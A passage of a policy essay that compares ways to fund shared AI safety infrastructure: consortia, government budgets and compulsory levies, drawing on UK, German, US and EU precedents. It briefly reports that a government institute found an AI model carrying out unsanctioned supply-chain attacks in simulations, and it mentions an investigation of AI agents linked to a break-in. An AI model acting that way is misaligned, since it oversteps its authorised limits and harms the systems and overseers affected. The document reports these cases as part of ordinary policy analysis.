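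The public backers include Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes and two UK research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The other backers listed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* are mostly philanthropic funds and investors, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. Google and Meta are not on the list, although Google DeepMind has a separate research partnership with AISI.

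AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60 projects, with an average award of about £450,000. The first awards came seven months after the launch, compared with about a year from call to awards in the AI Safety Fund's second round.

Governments in the coalition can still support their own researchers. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reported that the first round included four projects with Canadian researchers, and that money for Amii's two came through Canada's own safety institute programme. This may make joining easier for a finance ministry that doesn't want to send taxpayers' money abroad, but it probably also makes the £27 million less flexible than a single fund of the same size.

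The projects are new research in subjects such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is studying what rules and incentives would help keep AI systems safe. Another, at Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, is developing an AI system that checks its own hypotheses. This work could produce methods that evaluation suites later use, but it doesn't maintain the suites.

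In February, AISI said applications for another round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. If a grant round doesn't open, a researcher can usually apply elsewhere, but the maintainer of an incident database has less time to wait because there are servers to run and reports arrive every day.

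### How Germany pays for upkeep

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work that donors tend to neglect. It began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, with money from the federal budget, and had about €17 million to spend in 2024. In its first two years it committed more than €23 million to some 60 open-source projects, an average of about €383,000 each.

Log4j was one of them. In 2023 the agency commissioned about €600,000 of work on the software, which let some of its spare-time maintainers work on it for pay. The money came after the 2021 emergency, but it paid for maintenance beyond fixing the flaw that had made headlines.

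Applicants explain how widely people use their software, what else depends on it, and why it lacks the resources to stay secure. They also propose specific work worth at least €50,000. If the agency accepts, it signs a contract and pays as the maintainers reach agreed milestones. An agency funding AI safety infrastructure in the same way could ask applicants how many labs and regulators use a test suite, whether other suites run on its software, and how many people can fix it.

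Milestones protect taxpayers from paying for work that never happens, but they work less well for upkeep that can't be planned. A maintainer can promise to write automated tests by June but can't predict how many security reports will arrive before then. In 2025 the agency began a fellowship that pays maintainers for their time, which is a better way to fund reading reports and reviewing other people's changes.

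The PHP audit shows the same limit. The agency paid to find problems, but the deepest one surfaced only during the repairs. An audit contract should perhaps include a second payment for dealing with what the auditors find.

Completed milestones don't prove that software became safer. If the agency can't choose projects at random, it could compare those it funds with similar ones it narrowly turns down. That would be less convincing than a randomised trial, because the agency presumably prefers projects it expects to do well.

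The agency depends on the federal budget. After Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, parliament didn't pass a 2025 budget until September of that year, and German law limits new commitments until a budget passes. During that time, a fund can keep paying under contracts it has already signed but may be unable to sign new ones. Maintainers are therefore safer with one two-year contract than with two successive one-year contracts.

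In 2025 the think tank OpenForum Europe, working with two research institutes, proposed a European version. It would receive at least €350 million from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, or €50 million a year, about three times what Germany's agency had in 2024. The EU plans its budget over seven years, so the fund would be less exposed to a single government's collapse. GitHub commissioned the study and hosts many of the projects that would benefit, so it had an interest in the outcome.

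This model would fit the smaller AI resources well. An incident database would cost an estimated $286,000 a year, which is less than the average German award, and the suite of agent tasks would cost $1.12 million a year. At about $1.30 to the pound, a year of both would cost less than 1% of the extra £120 million that the UK has promised AISI.

### What US proposals would put on the federal budget

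Three US proposals from 2026 would expand the government's role in overseeing frontier AI. Each would divide the cost differently between taxpayers and developers.

| Proposal | Work for government staff | Work that developers would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act draft | Writing rules, licensing private verifiers and handling their reports | Annual audits by outside firms |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Testing the most capable models, setting standards, certifying assessors and giving grants | Annual audits by outside firms |
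| ARI's blueprint | Examining every covered developer | Private verifiers, if a market for them develops |

The *FRONTIER Act*, a draft US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary's office would set minimum requirements for the labs' safety plans and license "independent verification organisations" to assess whether the largest developers control their risks adequately. The top tier of developers covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

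The verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The draft also requires a wider group of developers to hire an auditor every year, and bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. Taxpayers would pay for supervision of the auditors, while the labs would pay for the audits. This would keep the federal cost down, but the office would still need technical experts who could recognize a poor audit.

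OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government a larger share of the testing. It asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, with "sufficient funding", faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would test the most capable models before their release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. The part of the plan closest to paying for shared infrastructure would let CAISI give grants to organisations that develop evaluations and audits.

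The plan sets a deadline for testing. If CAISI missed it because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would stop a slow agency from holding up every launch, but underfunding CAISI would then weaken the requirement without anyone having to repeal it.

CAISI would need more people in some months than its average workload suggests. If five labs each released four models a year and each test took six people one month, CAISI would need ten people on average. If all five labs released a model in the same month, it would need 30. Congress would have to pay for some spare staff or let CAISI bring in contractors when several models arrived together.

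*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies most heavily on public staff. Government examiners with "dedicated funding and hiring authority" would test models and inspect safety practices at each covered developer from the start. Private verifiers could share the work later if the government found enough good ones. Labs would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, so that a lab couldn't threaten to withhold payment from a strict verifier.

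ARI doesn't say how much its examiners would cost. The earlier estimate for a team of six at each of five labs was $7.5 million a year, which would have taken three-quarters of the $10 million CAISI's predecessor had in 2024, before any spending on computing. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is much longer than a typical grant, but the expiry date could encourage a reluctant developer to wait.

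The blueprint models its examination of the labs on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. But the Federal Reserve doesn't rely on annual appropriations from Congress, and it collects fees from large banks to cover the cost of supervising them. A lab supervisor that relied on the yearly budget would lack one of the features that make the Federal Reserve's supervision steady.

### Does public money buy independence?

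A good argument for government funding is that taxpayers are not the companies being tested. AISI's record offers some support for this. In September 2026, seven months after announcing OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A body that OpenAI controlled would probably not have published that finding.

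AISI still depends on the labs for access to unreleased models. This access comes through voluntary agreements, so a lab that disliked AISI's findings could offer less next time. Unlike more funding, a compulsory testing law would reduce that risk.

Labs can also become important suppliers to public bodies. The UK government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will work on detecting biological threats rather than judging the two companies, so the arrangement may do little harm in this case. An agency that tested their models would be much less independent if two-thirds of its resources came from them.

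Labs can also gain influence over public funders through people who work for both. In 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's public funders, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Onwurah did not allege that Anthropic had influenced any grant, but public funders evidently need the same rules on outside jobs that they might demand from a consortium.

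### Rich developers and poorer taxpayers

AISI's planned £60 million a year is roughly ten hours of Anthropic's recent revenue, or less than £1 for each person in the UK, so neither payer would notice the cost much.

Who benefits is a better guide. The public, including people who never buy an AI product, gains when a tester finds a dangerous ability before criminals do. But a lab also benefits directly when government experts find a weakness in its safeguards, since a private security firm would charge for that work. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont.

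In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office offered AISI's help with independent evaluation to AI companies and AISI's expertise to other countries. If AISI does the companies' testing for free, British taxpayers will be subsidising some of the world's most valuable firms. The government could charge for work that a lab requests and pay for the tests that AISI chooses itself. It would then need a rule to stop the paid work from crowding out AISI's own tests.

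Governments can also free ride on each other. US and European officials can use Inspect without paying the UK. AISI's agreements to collaborate with Germany and Australia may lead to more sharing, but a commitment to pay for one engineer would help maintainers more.

### Elections, salaries and foreign users

The UK's four-year plan for AISI outlasted DSIT, the department that wrote it. In July 2026, less than nine months after the plan came out, Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would close the department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* confirmed that AISI would move there too.

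The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT "a mistake", mainly because splitting its work among three departments would make coordination harder. But AISI's extra £120 million came three months later. Political change can raise or cut a budget, and a maintainer cannot easily predict which. DSIT had also described its own figures as a guide that it might revise.

Longer contracts with a notice period would help here too. Parliament might still cancel one, but it would have to do so openly and perhaps pay compensation.

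Salaries are harder to fix. For most technical research posts, AISI offers between £65,000 and £145,000 plus a generous pension, but leading labs can pay far more. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff, and that security clearance can keep experts out of classified discussions if they haven't lived in the UK for long.

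AISI has nonetheless hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay isn't the only factor. Raising the pay of 100 technical staff by £100,000 each would cost about £10 million a year before pensions and taxes, or a sixth of AISI's original annual budget. Ministers could afford it, but they would have to defend paying many civil servants more than the prime minister. OpenAI suggests copying the flexible hiring rules the US used for its semiconductor programme, and ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special pay powers. A contract with an outside evaluator avoids civil-service pay scales, but the evaluator's profit or overheads add to the price.

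Foreign users have more reason to distrust another government's judgments than its software. A French or Indian tester can read Inspect's code, change it and keep a copy if the UK stops supporting it. But a Chinese developer is unlikely to trust a low score from CAISI, which is part of a government trying to keep American companies ahead. The joint UK-US assessment of Kimi K3 only partly addresses this distrust, because the two countries are close allies. Letting testers from a less closely aligned country rerun part of the test would be more persuasive to foreign users, if the hosts could keep the dangerous questions secure.

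## Paying through a compulsory levy

A levy makes payment a legal duty, whereas a consortium has to keep persuading its members to pay and a government has to find room in its budget. A lab in the five-lab example therefore couldn't save its $2 million a year by leaving. This ends free riding among the companies the law covers, but lawmakers have to decide which companies to cover and how to divide the cost among them.

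### What the law has to settle

Legislators usually set a threshold so that small companies don't pay. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed different thresholds for safety regulation: 10²⁵ operations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed the companies this would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. A levy could use the same test. Counting research spending is useful because it includes labs that train powerful models before they earn much revenue.

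A threshold can give companies a reason to stay just below it. If a developer with $499 million in revenue pays nothing and one with $501 million pays the full charge, the extra $2 million in sales may not be worth having. Lawmakers can avoid this by charging every developer only for revenue above $500 million.

The law can fix either the levy's rate or the total it raises. With a fixed rate, income rises and falls with the industry's revenue, so if AI revenue tripled, the levy would too, even if the test suites cost no more to run. With a fixed total, an official sets the budget first and then divides it among the payers. That suits upkeep better, provided someone revises the budget as the work grows. The NVD fell behind when its workload grew much faster than its budget.

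Somebody also has to collect the money, spend it and approve the budget. One agency could do all of this, but its managers would then decide how much money the agency gets. Splitting the jobs provides a check, but it requires more staff and slows decisions.

### Raising $20 million from three developers

Suppose a law has to raise $20 million a year from three developers with annual revenues of $68 billion, $20 billion and $2 billion. The largest resembles Anthropic, which would take in $68 billion a year if every quarter matched its third quarter of 2026.

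| How to divide the bill | Developer with $68 billion | Developer with $20 billion | Developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $6.7 million (0.01% of revenue) | $6.7 million (0.03%) | $6.7 million (0.33%) |
| By revenue | $15.1 million (0.02%) | $4.4 million (0.02%) | $0.44 million (0.02%) |
| By training compute | $6.0 million (0.01%) | $10.0 million (0.05%) | $4.0 million (0.20%) |

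If the three developers paid equal amounts, the smallest would pay 34 times as large a fraction of its revenue as the largest. A levy proportional to revenue would take the same fraction from all three. Exempting each developer's first $500 million of revenue would change the proportional payments only slightly, to $15.3 million for the largest, $4.4 million for the middle one and $0.34 million for the smallest.

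The definition of revenue matters for AI companies that also have other businesses. If the middle developer also earned $380 billion from advertising, a charge on its whole revenue would raise its share from $4.4 million to $17 million. The developer with the most AI revenue would then pay only $2.9 million. Charging AI revenue alone is fairer, but it requires accounting rules for products that are only partly AI, such as a search engine that includes a chatbot.

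The last row divides the bill by the computing each developer uses to train models, on the assumption that the middle developer does half of the year's training, the largest 30% and the smallest 20%. A good argument for this base is that a lab can train a dangerous model long before it has many customers. The levy would also reach developers that give their models away.

Compute is harder to check than revenue, though cloud bills would help, and a count of it can be incomplete. New York's definition of a frontier model, for example, counts the original training run and any later modifications to that model, but not abandoned experiments. It also excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions, although using more of it can make the model considerably more capable.

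A compute charge of this size would hardly discourage training. If the three developers used 2 × 10²⁸ operations between them, the levy would come to $1 million for every 10²⁷ operations. Chip time for that many operations would cost about $1.4 billion, assuming an AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, so the levy would add less than 0.1%.

Revenue is probably the better starting point for the levy, since companies' auditors already check it. A minimum fee could ensure that developers with large models but few sales also contribute.

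### US drug-review fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as a model for AI testing, because the company that wants to sell the product pays for the review and the agency still decides whether to approve it.

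A drug application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and companies also pay yearly fees for medicines already on the market. Together the fees bring in more than $1 billion a year and cover about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. About 80% of the money comes from the yearly fees, so the FDA doesn't have to lay off reviewers when few applications arrive. An AI testing body that charged only when a lab released a model would have to lay off staff when there were few releases.

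Review times roughly halved during the 1990s. The fees paid for many more reviewers but came with deadlines that the FDA had agreed to meet, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the money alone.

Congress can't simply replace its own funding with the fees, because the law lets the FDA collect them only if Congress keeps its spending on drug review above a set level. But the fee programme expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. The companies have some bargaining power in these talks because the agency could lose most of its drug-review budget if Congress missed the deadline.

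### The fee behind the US audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB is a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It gets nearly all its money from listed companies and stockbrokers, and very little from the audit firms it inspects.

Each year the PCAOB proposes a budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves or changes it. The PCAOB then divides most of the total among listed companies in proportion to their market value, and the smallest pay nothing. An auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that owes the fee. Listed companies can hardly do without one, so this rule collects the fee effectively and at little cost. An AI law could similarly stop licensed evaluators from certifying a developer that hadn't paid.

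The PCAOB's budget was about $400 million in 2025. The SEC cut it by about 9% for 2026, to $362 million, although the companies that pay the levy could easily have paid the old amount. House Republicans also tried in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. A levy protects a body from payers who are reluctant to fund it, but the officials who approve its budget can still cut it.

In 2024 PCAOB inspectors found serious shortcomings in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. They deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. These figures don't show how much worse auditing would be without the fee.

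### Europe's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for their own supervision. europe.pub reported that the European Commission charged them €58.2 million in total to cover enforcement in 2025. No platform has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the previous year.

The Commission estimates its costs and splits them among platforms mainly by number of users. Because of that cap, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable platforms make up the difference, which Meta complained about. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a lab can have billions of dollars in revenue and still lose money, as Anthropic did on its operations in the third quarter of 2026.

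Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the fees in five court cases. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on Meta's and TikTok's first fees. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to each company, but the law required it to do so in a general regulation. The court didn't reject the duty to pay or find that the companies had paid too much. It kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure.

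New York's law requires developers to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. In the three-developer example, the smallest would pay 15 times as much under equal shares as under shares based on revenue, a difference large enough to justify a lawsuit. This drafting mistake is easy to repeat, so a legislature should specify the base and the counting method in the law itself, or say exactly who must set them and how.

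### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's gambling levy is the closest comparison with a consortium, because it replaced voluntary payments. Gambling companies used to have to give to organisations that research, prevent or treat gambling harm, but each could choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. In 2019 five of the largest companies promised to increase their contributions to 1% of what they keep after paying winners. Voluntary giving could therefore grow under pressure, but it still depended on a few large firms.

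In 2022 NHS England stopped accepting funds for its gambling clinics from GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the donations, because it was concerned about conflicts of interest. Some evaluators, including METR, refuse lab money for similar reasons. A levy might make the labs' money acceptable to them, because the labs couldn't withdraw it or choose who got it.

Since April 2025 gambling operators have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying winners, and most online companies pay the top rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. The Gambling Commission collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

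It is too early to tell whether the levy has reduced gambling harm, but it has led GambleAware, which depended on the old system, to decide to close by the end of March 2026. If a country introduced an AI levy, philanthropists might similarly stop funding evaluators before the new money arrived. A year of overlap between philanthropic and levy funding would be a sensible precaution.

| Levy | What sets each company's share | Who approves or sets the amount | Yearly sum | Main weakness |
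|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug fees | Applications and products on sale | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | More than $1 billion | Payers help negotiate the targets |
| US audit fee | Market value | SEC | Budget of $362 million for 2026 | SEC can cut the budget |
| EU platform fee | Users, with a cap based on profit | European Commission | €58.2 million for 2025 | Loss-making platforms pay nothing |
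| British gambling levy | Money kept after paying winners | Parliament sets the rates | About £100 million expected | Voluntary funders may leave early |

### Do fees make a regulator serve the payers?

A common objection to levies is that an agency will go easy on the companies that pay its staff. For example, the US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could change supervisors by changing its type of licence. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office's supervision in 2007.

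Washington Mutual, another bank the office supervised, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's income. The bank collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress later abolished the office. A Senate investigation found that the office's examiners had identified hundreds of serious problems at the bank over five years but had not made it fix them.

The fees mattered there because a bank could take them elsewhere. AI developers could do the same if several US states each licensed evaluators, charged fees and let developers choose between them. If only one body can collect the levy, a developer can't punish it by switching to a more lenient one.

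The research on drug fees is mixed. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, but a larger analysis by Carpenter's group in 2012 reached a similar result. By contrast, Ernst Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had not risen significantly after the fees began.

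Both findings could be right. The fees paid for more reviewers, which should improve decisions, while the deadlines may have rushed some decisions. The deadlines therefore deserve more criticism than the payments, although the companies wanted the deadlines in return for paying. AI labs would probably ask for quick testing in exchange for a levy. OpenAI's blueprint would already let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline.

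Influence can also come through jobs. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had used confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of that information came from a PCAOB employee KPMG had hired. The fee had little to do with this, since listed companies pay most of it and a better-paid job could have tempted a taxpayer-funded inspector just as much.

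There is also evidence that industry money can support findings the industry doesn't want. Vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of a Harvard study linking fine particles to earlier deaths, and largely confirmed the result. Kalkar and colleagues point to the institute's separate committees for choosing and reviewing research, which work independently of the sponsors. One case isn't enough to show that this arrangement always works, but it counts against the view that funders always get the answers they want.

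A fixed total also protects an AI testing body's budget if a payer leaves. In the three-developer example, the largest pays about 76% of the levy when shares are based on revenue. If it left the market, the other two would owe $18.2 million and $1.8 million, and the body would still have its $20 million. Its managers would therefore have less reason than a consortium's managers to keep the largest payer happy.

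### Which AI laws charge developers?

The clearest example is New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay the costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they pay their share. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office can charge a developer that pays late an amount equal to what it owes.

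Most of this money will support a regulator, but the office must also run a system for reporting critical safety incidents and, from 2028, publish a yearly report with anonymised information about them. The charge can cover those costs, so New York will soon have a small levy that partly pays for an incident database. The public will see only summaries, because the law exempts individual reports from public records requests.

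The US House of Representatives' draft FRONTIER Act (2026) has a much narrower fee. It would cover only the cost of registering large developers, defined for this purpose as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. If registration cost $600,000 a year and six developers qualified, each would pay $100,000 a year under an equal split.

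A developer that failed to pay would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. That is more than enough to enforce a $100,000 fee, but over a year it comes to $3.65 million, much less than the $15.1 million the largest developer owes in the example. A larger levy would need penalties that grow with the debt, or a ban on operating, like New York's.

| Law or proposal | What developers pay for | Does it fund shared infrastructure? |
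|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | The office that administers the law | Partly, through incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act draft | Registration, plus auditors and verifiers they hire themselves | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | No |
| June 2026 draft federal bill | Auditors they hire themselves | It gives a federal testing agency taxpayers' money |

Laws that require audits also force developers to spend money, but each developer pays for work on its own models, and the auditor doesn't have to share its tests. The June 2026 draft bill would separately give CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That money would come from taxpayers, and each year it would be five times what the example levy would raise.

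British politicians have moved towards charging companies too. In 2024 a House of Commons committee said the £10 million the government had set aside for regulators' AI work was too little, and the next government should consider a one-off or recurring industry levy, Tech Monitor reported. A cybersecurity bill would let regulators recover their full costs through charges, as a minister explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 17* (2026). In October 2026 the government proposed adding powers over AI developers to the same bill. If the charging rules covered those developers, the developers would pay for their own supervision, but shared test suites would still have no levy of their own.

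### A separate administrator for the money

According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used $400,000 in tokens to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI, whose agents were under investigation, paid for them. A fund that OpenAI had to pay into but didn't control could have covered this urgent work.

Kalkar and colleagues proposed such a fund in November 2026 to pay independent verification organisations like those in the FRONTIER Act draft. They cite the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage investments, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Investors relied on those grades and lost heavily when the housing market fell.

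Under the proposal, companies would have to pay into a pool. A separate fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year. Neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern the administrator.

Evaluators would submit a plan for the work, and a committee would compare prices only among evaluators with the necessary skills and security. A company could object to the committee's choice if it could document a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

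Each company's fee would depend partly on how many model families it has, how much they change and how difficult they are to assess. This seems fair, because complicated work costs more. But if reporting a major change raises the fee, a company has a reason to call the change minor. It would be safer to base the fund's total on the workload and divide most of it among companies according to their revenue.

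The administrator would divide the money among five accounts.

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations of particular AI systems |
| Protected reserve | Repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting after repairs |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skills |
| Public reporting | Combined findings that anyone can read |
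| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals |

The protected reserve would suit an investigation like METR's, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Only the account for shared methods would clearly pay for common test suites, but its "open, time-limited grants" would repeat the upkeep problem that AI Safety Fund grants have had. If each account got a fifth of a $20 million levy, the $4 million for shared methods could keep three suites of agent tasks and the public incident database running for a year. But the grants would have to be renewable and allow spending on maintenance.

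Nobody has tried this system on frontier AI, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't exist. Some of the authors work for organisations that might bid for the contracts. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which an independent board would assign credit rating agencies to certain investments, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set up the board. Assigning evaluators takes business away from companies that are good at winning clients, so some of them will probably resist it.

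The administrator would also operate under the body that licenses evaluators, although it would have separate governance. If a new government abolished that body, the fund could end too. Keeping the fund's reserve in a trust would protect money it had already collected. Meta set up a similar trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, with an initial $130 million over six years. But that trust depends on Meta to add money, whereas a levy would bring in new money every year.

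### Levies, AI taxes and compulsory insurance

A levy for safety tests differs in purpose from a general tax on AI, which supporters want either to replace income tax that governments might lose if AI takes people's jobs or to slow AI down. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) argues that such a tax would raise the cost of AI for users, hurt smaller firms most and push investment abroad. Ostertag works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies.

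These objections depend on the size of the tax. A 1% tax on the three developers' combined revenue would raise $900 million, while the example levy takes about 0.02%. The levy is meant only to raise money for tests, so unlike a tax meant to slow AI, it can succeed without changing developers' plans.

Lawmakers could also make developers buy insurance. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual insurer they own together. The mutual could spend part of its premiums on inspections and safety research.

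A mutual insurer that covered every large developer would benefit more from shared tests than any one lab does, so it would have more reason to pay for them. But the developers would own it, and the law would require them to buy cover without saying how much the insurer must spend on research. Most of the premiums might also go into reserves for future claims. Trout warns against a broader mandate for routine risks, under which insurers competing for customers might charge too little and do too little to check their safety. Insurance may be worthwhile for other reasons, but a levy would pay for upkeep more directly.

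### Higher prices, relocation and foreign developers

Developers may pass the levy on to customers. In the example, revenue shares would add at most about 5 cents a year to a $20-a-month subscription. Under equal shares, a customer of the smallest developer would pay up to 80 cents more a year. Customers, who benefit from safer products, would hardly notice either amount, but equal shares could annoy a small developer whose larger competitors pay almost nothing per customer.

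A developer would not necessarily avoid paying by moving abroad. New York's law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, even partly, so a developer would have to both close its offices there and stop serving New York. If the state supplied 5% of the largest developer's revenue, that developer would lose $3.4 billion in sales by leaving to avoid a charge of $15.1 million.

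Regulation as a whole can still affect where labs release their models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures, which aren't about fees, suggest that a country should worry more about slow or unclear testing rules than about a 0.02% charge, and should avoid tying a simple levy to a complicated approval process.

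Foreign companies are a bigger problem for countries with few leading labs of their own. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most of the best models are developed outside the UK's jurisdiction, by American and Chinese firms. But the EU charges American and Chinese platforms for supervising them. The companies have fought the fees in court, but have a strong reason to obey the law if they want to keep doing business in Europe. The UK could likewise charge foreign labs based on their UK sales.

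That doesn't work as well for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The developer may have no sales in the country, and the committee warns that these models are difficult to control after release. A levy could instead apply to cloud companies that sell access to these models. A cloud company with $1 billion of such sales would pay about $220,000 at the rate in the example. People who run the models on their own machines wouldn't pay, but collecting a few cents from each wouldn't be worth the effort.

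Some free riding by open-weight developers is tolerable, because evaluators can download their models and test them without permission. The lost revenue matters more if these developers grow while the companies that pay shrink. Lawmakers should review the list of payers every year or two, or the levy may end up charging labs that no longer lead the field for testing other developers' models.

### Keeping the money for its purpose

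Governments have often spent fees on other things or left them unspent. Before 2011, Congress repeatedly stopped the US patent office from spending all the fees it collected, and kept hundreds of millions of dollars for the general budget. Meanwhile, the office built up a large backlog of applications, even though applicants had paid for the reviews.

Ring-fencing the money makes this harder, but the government can still offset the levy by cutting its own funding. Suppose a British levy gave the AI Security Institute £15 million a year for shared tests, and ministers then cut its ordinary budget by the same amount. The levy would have gone where the law required, yet the institute would have no more money than before. The US rule on drug fees is a good defence against this, because the government can't collect the fees unless it keeps up its own spending.

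Money raised by a levy can also go unspent. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a fee, which they passed on to customers, to fund a permanent storage site for their waste, but the government never opened one. In 2013, when the fund held roughly $30 billion, a court ordered the government to stop charging the fee.

The same thing could happen on a small scale if an AI levy began before anyone had agreed which tests to support. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to say in advance what happens to unused balances. One simple rule would let the fund keep enough for a year of upkeep and deduct anything above that from the next year's bills. A fund that spends $20 million a year on upkeep and has $26 million in the bank would then collect $14 million the following year.

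## Combining the payers in a worked funding plan

Each payer has a main weakness that another can partly cover. A consortium can start quickly, but its members can leave. A levy is hard to avoid but slow to set up. A government can pay for things the labs would rather not fund.

| Test | Consortium of labs | Government budget | Compulsory levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | Weak once members' commitments end | Fair, but elections and budget cuts can end it | Good, though officials can still cut the budget |
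| Growth with workload | Only if members agree to pay more | Poor unless a contract requires it | Good if someone resets the total every year |
| Independence from the companies tested | Weak | Good, though testers still need the labs' cooperation | Good if the labs don't choose who gets the money |
| Speed of starting | Months | Months through an existing agency, longer for a new one | Probably years |
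| Reach beyond one country | Can span countries, but may leave out important labs | Weak unless governments join together | Covers foreign companies that sell in the country |

The tests don't matter equally for every resource. Independence matters a great deal for published test scores, because a lab may want to raise its own. It matters less for a red-team corpus, because a lab that weakens the corpus also weakens its own safeguards.

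### Matching payers to resources

Three considerations help match a resource with a payer. If the owner can shut out non-payers, labs have a reason to pay for access. If publication would spoil the resource, the owner has to restrict access anyway, so charging does little extra harm. If the resource depends on data from companies that have reasons to refuse, money alone won't be enough.

| Resource | Can the owner shut out non-payers? | Would publication spoil it? | Must companies supply the data? | Best payers |
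|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Not once the code is public | No | No | Government |
| Private evaluation suites | Yes | Yes | Only access to unreleased models | Levy and government for independent scores; labs for extra testing |
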